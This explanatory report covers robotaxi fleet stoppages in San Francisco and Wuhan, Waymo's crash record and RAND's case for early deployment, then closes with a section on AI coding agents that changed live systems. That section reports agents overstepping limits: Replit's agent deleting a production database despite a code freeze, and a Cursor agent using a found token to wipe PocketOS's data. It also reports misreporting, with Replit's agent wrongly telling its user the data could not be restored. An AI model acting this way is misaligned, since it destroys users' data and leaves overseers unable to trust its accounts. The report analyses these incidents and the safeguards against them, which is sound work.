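Waymo runs a telephone hotline as a backup for when a car gets stuck and the usual remote help isn't working. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times that day, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that "we did not perform well in that regard". Waymo said that the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the hotline failed at the same time as the remote help.

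Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, said that even when firefighters reach remote staff, the staff sometimes can't move the car, so the fire crew has to do it. The head of the city's emergency management department complained that this turns first responders into "default roadside assistance".

Waymo's injury statistics, which compare well with those of human drivers, would not include a patient who got worse because an ambulance was late.

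### How the queue got out of hand

According to KQED, Waymo employed 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That can be plenty on a normal day, when most cars drive for long periods without requesting help. The number of assistants on duty on 20 December isn't public, because Waymo wouldn't tell the hearing the ratio of assistants to cars in operation.

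An invented example shows how quickly such a system can go wrong. Suppose 600 robotaxis share 20 assistants, and each request takes an assistant two minutes. The team can then handle ten requests a minute. If the cars send five a minute at random times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than a second. At nine a minute, the average wait is about half a minute. A manager might reasonably conclude from these figures that the team was big enough.

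Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help once every 40 minutes of driving. At first that produces 15 requests a minute, five more than the assistants can answer. The queue grows quickly, then more slowly, because cars already waiting don't send more requests.

| Time since all the assistants became busy | Cars standing still | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 91 | 7 minutes |
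| 1 hour | 160 | 14 minutes |
| Several hours | 200 | 18 minutes |

Demand rose only two-thirds above its busy level of nine a minute, but waits grew from half a minute to 15 minutes.

A real stoppage could easily be worse, because stopped cars cause traffic jams, and a car in a jam is harder to help. If each request took three minutes instead of two, the number of stopped cars would eventually reach 333, and the wait for a new request would be 47 minutes.

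The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested shortly after the blackout that poor management of the queue may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. He noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who helps the second car in such a line achieves nothing until someone helps the first. Smith was speculating about the cause, but any company that handles each car's request separately faces the problem he describes.

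In the invented example, the company could double the number of assistants, halve how often the cars request help, or park half the cars. Any one of these would cut the average wait to a few seconds at most. Parking is much easier at the start, because cars can't drive to a depot through streets they have already blocked. Phil Koopman, the automated driving researcher who criticised Tesla's recall, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He called the blackout an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

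### What Waymo changed

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce how often its cars request help. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, told the March hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars don't need to contact an assistant at every dark signal. Cooper said that Waymo had also changed how its operations team responds to power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added. He also wouldn't commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software.

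Telling the cars about the outage is a better remedy than hiring more people because it prevents the surge. But it means giving up some checks that Waymo once thought worth having, since a car that misjudges a dark junction could kill someone, while waiting for advice usually just annoys people. Waymo's account doesn't give the share of the 7,000 crossings in which an assistant helped, so it is hard to tell how much protection the checks provided.

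The remedy also works only if the cars can receive the message. Smith pointed out that if the power cut had taken down wireless communications, the cars couldn't have received any help, and he didn't know whether Waymo had an alternative to the phone networks. An earthquake could cut off power and communications at the same time and damage the roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

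Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to regulate remote assistance and require a backup for it. Tying permits to fleet size makes sense because a company with only 50 cars can cope with a blackout by sending staff to fetch them.

Smith, who has spent four years pressing for a minimum standard, also wants a stricter definition of a minimal risk condition. The current definition lets a car halt in its lane. He says a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for advice where a human driver wouldn't. That would be awkward for a robotaxi company, because a Level 3 car needs someone ready to take over.

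In January, Waymo refused to tell the California Public Utilities Commission in a public meeting how many cars had stalled or when, calling the information a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. City officials had a count of the stoppages by March, but Waymo still wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Without that figure, a city can't work out how badly a similar event would affect its ambulances.

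### The 30-second rule and the Fourth of July

California had already passed a law that deals with part of the problem. Since 1 July 2026, AB 1777 has required companies that run autonomous vehicles to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes the dispatcher waited in December.

The rule is good because it is clear and easy to check. To obey it during a disaster, a company needs either staff who have little to do on ordinary days or a way to move people to the hotline immediately. But the law's time limit covers only answering the phone, so a robotaxi may still be blocking a fire engine even if the company answers the firefighter's call in ten seconds.

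Three days after the rule took effect, Waymo's cars got stuck again. More than 100,000 people had gone to the San Francisco waterfront for the Independence Day fireworks, and some spent over three hours behind robotaxis on the way home, according to Small's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that dozens of cars stalled in the gridlock and several ran out of battery. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymo cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours.

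This time a crowd was the cause, so better handling of dark signals did little to help. Waymo also had less of an excuse, since the date of the fireworks was known a year in advance. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted San Francisco as the birthplace of autonomous vehicles, has since asked the state for tighter rules. He wants the cars to be reliable in extraordinary conditions as well as safe in normal ones.

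### The stoppage in Wuhan

Wuhan is the largest base of Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police there began to receive reports that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went out to deal with the cars.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. He described the journey to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The app showed the trip as still in progress, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice blamed a "network issue". The doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because fast traffic was passing. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Apollo Go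 offered him that ride and another for free, plus two 20-yuan vouchers.

Other passengers had mixed results with the emergency button. One pressed it after waiting ten minutes, reached an agent within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

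The police have confirmed much less than many reports of the incident imply. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) separates the official statement from what an individual officer and local media said.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Numerous cars stopped in the road and couldn't move | Official police statement |
| Nobody was injured | Official police statement |
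| The cause was probably a "system failure" | Official police statement, as a preliminary view |
| At least 100 cars stopped | A traffic officer, in a video from a Shanghai news outlet |
| Some people sat in their cars for nearly two hours | Passengers and local media |
| Other vehicles ran into the back of some robotaxis | Videos that people posted online |
| The network failed | A recorded message and a customer service agent |
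| The cars lost their link to Baidu's servers | Press reports, and an engineering professor's inference |

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the driving software was unlikely to have stopped so many cars at once, and that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely. An unnamed person in the industry suggested that an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check, which stopped the cars by design. Both explanations could be right, because a company might well program a car to stop when it loses contact with anyone who could help.

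Both explanations are still guesses. "System failure" could cover anything from a bad software update to a faulty server, and Baidu had not revealed the cause by September. The lost link is the best explanation, mainly because the message in Lu's car and the agent who spoke to the other passenger both said the network was at fault.

Whatever went wrong, the way the cars stopped made it more dangerous. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car did leave the main carriageway, but only after the emergency system responded to him. If his account is right, the car could still drive and was waiting for permission. It would have been safer for the car to drive itself to the next exit or lay-by, using its cameras and other sensors, and stop there.

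### Why a hundred cars don't stop by coincidence

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each is stuck in the road 5% of the time, which would make for terrible service. If the cars got stuck independently, the chance of finding 100 or more stuck at any given moment would be only about one in 12 billion. So when 100 cars stop together, we can be sure they share a cause even before anyone investigates.

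Failures with a shared cause are also much harder to clear up. Suppose two cities each have 1,000 robotaxis and ten recovery crews, and a crew needs half an hour to clear a car. In both cities, each car gets stuck once a year on average, but the cars fail independently in the first city and all on the same evening in the second.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Times that each car gets stuck | About once a year | Once a year |
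| Cars that get stuck on the worst day | Eight or nine | 1,000 |
| Average time to clear a car | Half an hour | 25 hours |
| Total hours of blocked lane in a year | 500 | 25,000 |

The two fleets have the same number of breakdowns per car, but the second blocks the city's roads for 50 times as long.

The example is too pessimistic in one way. If a server failure stops the cars, the company may be able to release them all within minutes by repairing the server, without sending anyone out. Most of the San Francisco cars moved again without a tow truck. On the other hand, the blocked roads would also slow down recovery crews.

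In San Francisco, the cars stopped because the team of assistants they shared couldn't answer fast enough. In Wuhan, if the usual explanation is correct, they stopped because a connection they shared broke. More assistants would have helped in San Francisco but not in Wuhan. A second phone network might have helped in Wuhan, but only if the fault was in the network and not in Baidu's servers. Cars that could at least get out of traffic without advice would have done much less harm in both cities.

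### China's freeze on new permits

In April 2026 China stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed sources. The industry ministry and two other agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements. Companies couldn't add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report and that the ministries didn't comment.

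The freeze left most existing services alone. Baidu had to stop in Wuhan, but its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said they were operating normally elsewhere. This was a sensible compromise because passengers in other cities kept a service that had not failed, while the number of cars that could stop together didn't grow during the review. The freeze was hard on the rivals, which had to delay expansion because of another company's fault, but regulators could not know at first whether the rivals' cars had the same weakness.

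Regulators finished the review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits in July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. In October the carmaker Xpeng announced that it had received a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

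The review's main weakness was secrecy. In early April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. As a result, robotaxi companies in other countries can't learn much from the Wuhan stoppage, whereas airlines can learn from a plane crash.

### A national standard and a partial restart

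China approved its first compulsory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The industry ministry had started work on the standard in 2025, according to 法治网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), so the Wuhan stoppage didn't prompt it, but it does cover some of what went wrong there.

When a Level 4 car can't continue, it has to try to reach a safe place where it won't obstruct traffic and stop there, Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told 唐 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*. The article doesn't mention lost connections, but a car that halts in the middle of an elevated ring road has not achieved that aim, whatever made it stop. The car also can't rely on a driver inside it as a fallback. According to EVMagz, an earlier draft of the standard allowed Level 4 cars to use remote assistance and required them to give way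 to emergency services.

潘 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？* that manufacturers will have to produce a "safety file", which is another name for a safety case. They must update the file whenever they enlarge their fleet, enter a new area or change their software. A Pony AI representative told 潘 that the industry has plenty of road-test data but no systematic way to turn it into an argument.

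The duty to update the file when the fleet grows could be the most valuable part, provided inspectors use it to ask what would happen if all the cars stopped at once. They might not, because the standard requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and that comparison covers one vehicle at a time. Human taxi drivers don't all stop in the road when their employer's server fails, so there is no human record to compare a fleet with.

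In Wuhan, Baidu didn't wait for the new standard. Residents saw its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. By the start of August, people could order rides in three districts, mostly on simpler suburban roads. In one district, Caidian, users could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

Restarting in a few quiet districts limits how many people another stoppage could affect and resembles the early steps of a staged deployment. But Baidu had not said what it had repaired, so passengers could not judge whether the cars would stop in the road again the next time they lost contact with the company.

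## Waymo's crash record and the cost of waiting

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. They had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. This is the best evidence against demanding strict proof of safety before deployment, because Waymo could not have collected it without deploying the cars. A regulator who insisted on such proof in 2020 would have kept them off the road, and more people would have been hurt.

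### How much safer the cars are

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It compares them with police records from the areas where it operates, leaving out motorways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the injury crash figures for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police.

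The most recent peer-reviewed comparison, also by Waymo's researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers on any type, and its largest improvement over them was at junctions.

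The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, which human drivers rarely do. So for *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, including doubtful cases.

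| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |
| | | Any injury | 82% (79–85%) |
| | | Any airbag deployed | 82% (77–85%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at junctions | 96% (87–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Any that a person would report | 68% (60–75%) |
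| | | Non-fatal injury | 81% (68–89%) |

(The ranges in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts and treat the human crash rate as exact.)

Waymo expects average drivers in San Francisco to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that IIHS uses. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and is weighted towards the busiest districts, whereas IIHS uses police reports from the whole urban area. Even against its lower benchmark, IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though Waymo had only about five such crashes there.

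Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because they have nobody inside to get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes. Even if a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile a passenger travels, an 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile is still a 64% reduction per passenger mile.

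The improvement is real and large, although its exact size is uncertain. Much of the remaining danger seems to come from other drivers. IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only about 40% less often.

### Deaths and other gaps

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but that is weak evidence that Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers in the same places would average 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have a one in three chance of none.

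The comparison also excludes motorways, so good results on city streets could not have ruled out problems with motorway driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on motorways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that Waymo paused motorway rides nationwide.

Nor do the figures include harms without a crash, such as the ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout.

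### Why road tests could not have proved this in advance

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. They started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

Miles without a death follow the same rule as trips without a serious failure. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below *r* per mile, a fleet must drive *n* miles without a death, where:

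*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r*, or about 3 ÷ *r*

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n*, the distance the cars must drive without a death, is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. Its total driverless mileage did not approach 275 million until the summer of 2026.

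Small improvements take much longer to prove. RAND estimated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show the difference. Over that distance there would be about 44 deaths, compared with 55 at the human rate. Chance can easily move a count of 44 by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate, like similar ones from Volvo and Mobileye, uses a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This inaccuracy matters most for very safe fleets, which can be shown sooner to be safer than human drivers. A fleet that cut deaths by 80% would average about one death in 435 million miles, just few enough to show that it is safer.

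Injuries provide evidence much faster because they are more common. American drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. A regulator could reasonably have asked for injury statistics long before death statistics were possible.

### RAND's case against waiting

In a 2017 RAND report called *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many more people would die if automated cars had to meet a strict safety standard before going on sale. They compared allowing sales once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

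*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths each year with and without automated cars. The results depend on assumptions about how much people will drive, how quickly they will switch to automated cars, and how fast both automated and ordinary cars will get safer. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs, so Kalra and Groves tried 500 scenarios.

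The 10% rule saved more lives over 15 years in nearly every scenario, and over 30 years in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the rule could save thousands more lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands more over 30.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example. If cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020 and become 90% safer by 2035, they save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000. (Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the report.)

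A smaller, invented example shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year in a country that can either release self-driving cars now, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, or wait ten years until they are 90% safer. If it releases them now, they do 10% of all driving in the first decade, which saves 400 lives a year, and half of all driving in the second, when they are 90% safer. If it waits, the number of lives saved depends on how quickly people then adopt the cars.

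| Policy | Lives saved in years 1–10 | Lives saved in years 11–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4,000 | 180,000 | 184,000 |
| Wait, then slow uptake (10% of driving) | 0 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Wait, then quick uptake (50% of driving) | 0 | 180,000 | 180,000 |

Waiting leads to 148,000 more deaths if uptake is slow but only 4,000 more if it is quick. Early release saves so many lives in this example mainly because it gets people into much safer cars sooner, not because of the small safety advantage in the first decade.

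### What the argument assumes

RAND expected automated cars to improve faster if they drove more, because their software learns from experience. Waymo's record offers limited support for this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. After 271 million miles, the figure was 82%. The methods and cities changed in between, and maintaining that standard in new places is an achievement. But at least on injuries, Waymo more closely resembles a company that waited until its cars were 75% safer than human drivers, not one that launched slightly safer cars and improved them while carrying the public.

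Another assumption is that the cars start out safer than people. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a freely available Level 4 driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

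That result also weakens the claim that testing before deployment is impractical. A system this bad has only a 5% chance of driving 1,000 miles without a crash, so even a short test would almost certainly expose it. Regulators can therefore reject dangerous systems after little testing, even though they can't prove in advance that a good one will save lives.

RAND's 10% rule is similarly hard to apply. The calculation that gives 5 billion miles for showing a 20% reduction in deaths gives about 22 billion for a 10% reduction. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a self-driving car had become safer than a human driver. A regulator applying the rule would have to rely on injury data, simulations and engineering evidence, or trust the company.

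The model also uses average death rates, so it doesn't capture a fault that affects every car at once. Suppose automated cars do 80% of the driving in the invented country, and a bad update makes them 100 times as deadly as human drivers for one day. Nearly 9,000 people would die. If the cars were otherwise 90% safer than human drivers, they would save nearly 29,000 lives a year, so it would take more than three such days a year to cancel the benefit, though the public would probably not tolerate even one.

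Public anger could reverse RAND's conclusion. In the invented example, suppose that early release might cause a backlash that bans the cars for the whole 20 years, while waiting carries no such risk. If uptake after waiting would be slow, waiting is better only if the chance of a ban is above 80%. If uptake would be quick, a chance of just over 2% is enough. Kalra herself said that a major backlash could lead to the greatest loss of life. She thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

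### Cruise and the backlash

The best test of that worry so far is Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October a human driver there hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car.

The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. But its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably made her injuries worse. Pulling out of traffic is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but this car did not detect the woman underneath it.

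Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said the company had shown it a video ending before the dragging, while Cruise said it had played the full recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to show the full video to regulators, often over poor internet connections, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging either. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

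On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The backlash ended Cruise's service but did not stop the industry. Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, up from 70,000 in 2022. Cruise's dishonesty makes it harder to tell what a serious crash would do to a company that reported it openly. Less serious incidents can also turn people against robotaxis. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, some residents protested and there was a call for local votes on the service, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025).

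We don't know whether suspending Cruise led to more deaths or fewer. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because they didn't have the mileage. The DMV could act without a crash rate because Cruise needed a permit. It suspended the company 22 days after the crash, whereas NHTSA took 28 months to get a recall of Tesla's Autopilot. A permit system lets a regulator stop a service quickly, so it can be useful even when the original approval rests on incomplete evidence.

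### What "safer than a human driver" settles

The evidence shows that replacing Waymo's cars with average human drivers would cause more injuries on the city streets where Waymo has driven most. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He is right that requiring zero crashes would be a bad standard.

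But the average human driver is a low standard in some ways, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". It would also be fair to compare the cars with a sober, attentive driver in a modern car. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that makes part of this comparison. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from 2018–21, but not all the drivers of those cars were sober or attentive.

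Waymo's record also does not show that another company's cars are safe, or that Waymo's own cars would be safe in snow. Its latest software could be safer or less safe than the overall record, because the 271 million miles combine many versions. Waymo decides whether a new version is "safe enough" before release, using a safety case rather than this record. So Waymo accepts that a developer should have evidence of safety before deployment, and the remaining dispute is over how much evidence to require and who should judge it.

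After deployment, regulators need mileage as well as crash reports to check whether that judgement was right. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other American robotaxi companies don't publish theirs, and federal rules don't require them to. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate whether those companies' cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

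## Software agents with permission to change live systems

Companies now let AI agents change software while customers are using it, and some of these agents have deleted the data or systems they were meant to work on. The best-documented accidents did limited damage, but agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies.

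The safety record of software agents is harder to judge than Waymo's. Waymo publishes both its mileage and its crashes, but most of what outsiders know about agents comes from individual accidents and laboratory tests.

### How an ordinary mistake becomes an outage

In a coding agent, a program called a harness connects a language model to other software. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes how the agent works. The model reads the user's goal and proposes a command, a file edit or a request to an online service. The harness carries this out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes its turn.

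An agent can use any permissions it holds unless its settings require it to ask first. It often holds them as an access token, which works like a key because the online service accepts requests from anyone who presents it.

Engineers usually keep at least two versions of a system. Customers use the production version, and developers try out changes on a staging version.

Agents work largely by trial and error. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, about 18% of 200-step tasks will include a mistake. Most of these mistakes do no harm, because the agent runs a test, gets an error message and tries something else. But an agent that confuses the production database with the staging one and deletes it can't undo the mistake unless somebody kept a backup.

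Such accidents often begin when an agent tries to fix a problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of real incidents, found that agents repeatedly deleted or overwrote working files while trying to fix something else.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days building a web app with an agent from Replit. He asked the agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then told it to freeze the code and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), not to change any code without permission.

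The agent deleted the production database despite the freeze, which was only an instruction in the conversation. It was working on the development version of the app, but nothing stopped it from changing production data.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was wrong, and LatestLY reproduces his later post saying the restoration had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. After an accident like this, the user should check the system itself rather than rely on the agent's description of the damage.

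Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its restoration tools and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change live code. The automatic separation is the most useful change because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction.

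### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

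The interruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of two AWS regions in mainland China, according to The Decoder. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that computing, storage and databases kept working. A separate AWS outage two months earlier had taken many companies' websites offline.

Amazon and its employees disagree about the cause:

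| Question | Employees, quoted in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Engineers let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" | An engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Who should have approved the change? | Normally a second person, but the engineers didn't need one | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Was AI to blame? | The outage was "entirely foreseeable" | No, any tool or manual action could have caused it |
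| Was there another outage? | Yes, an earlier one involved another Amazon AI tool | There was no second event that affected AWS |

Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that user error caused both incidents and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption, but the AI tool still had to use its broad permissions to delete the environment. A human engineer with the same access could have done the same, so it matters whether human engineers do this as often. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is much weaker than a measured comparison. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer blaming the user.

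Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to production systems. In March 2026 its retail business met to discuss a separate series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) reports that this reference disappeared from the document before the meeting, and that Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI and AI had not caused it.

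### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

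| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | Crane creates a Railway token to manage web domains, not knowing that it can also delete data |
| Friday afternoon | During a routine task in staging, the agent finds login details that don't match and decides to delete a storage volume |
| Moments later | It finds Crane's token in an unrelated file and uses it to delete the production volume; the recent backups disappear too |
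| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway's chief executive |
| Saturday | Drivers arrive to collect cars, but the rental companies have no record of their bookings. PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup and helps to reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails |
| Over 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the missing data |
| Later | Railway recovers the database |

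The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have intervened once it started. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, which came too late to help the rental companies that Saturday.

Crane and Railway agree that the token was too powerful but disagree about whether there was an alternative. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process made it easy to create the broadest kind. Both have a point, because the narrower tokens limit which projects someone can reach, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that lets someone manage domains without also letting them delete data.

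Railway already had a good safeguard, but it applied only to volumes deleted through its website, where customers had 48 hours to change their mind. When a program sent the same request directly, as the agent did, the deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to direct requests and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

Crane also blames Cursor, since the agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model can generate a plausible explanation like this one whether or not it is correct, so the broken rule is better evidence. It shows that written instructions can't be the only protection.

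Crane wants services to require confirmation before they delete anything, in a form that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to the owner's phone. An agent that has already decided to delete something could easily answer "yes" to an ordinary "Are you sure?"

### How often agents overstep

Accidents have continued. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes a report that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. But we can't determine how common such accidents are from a list of them.

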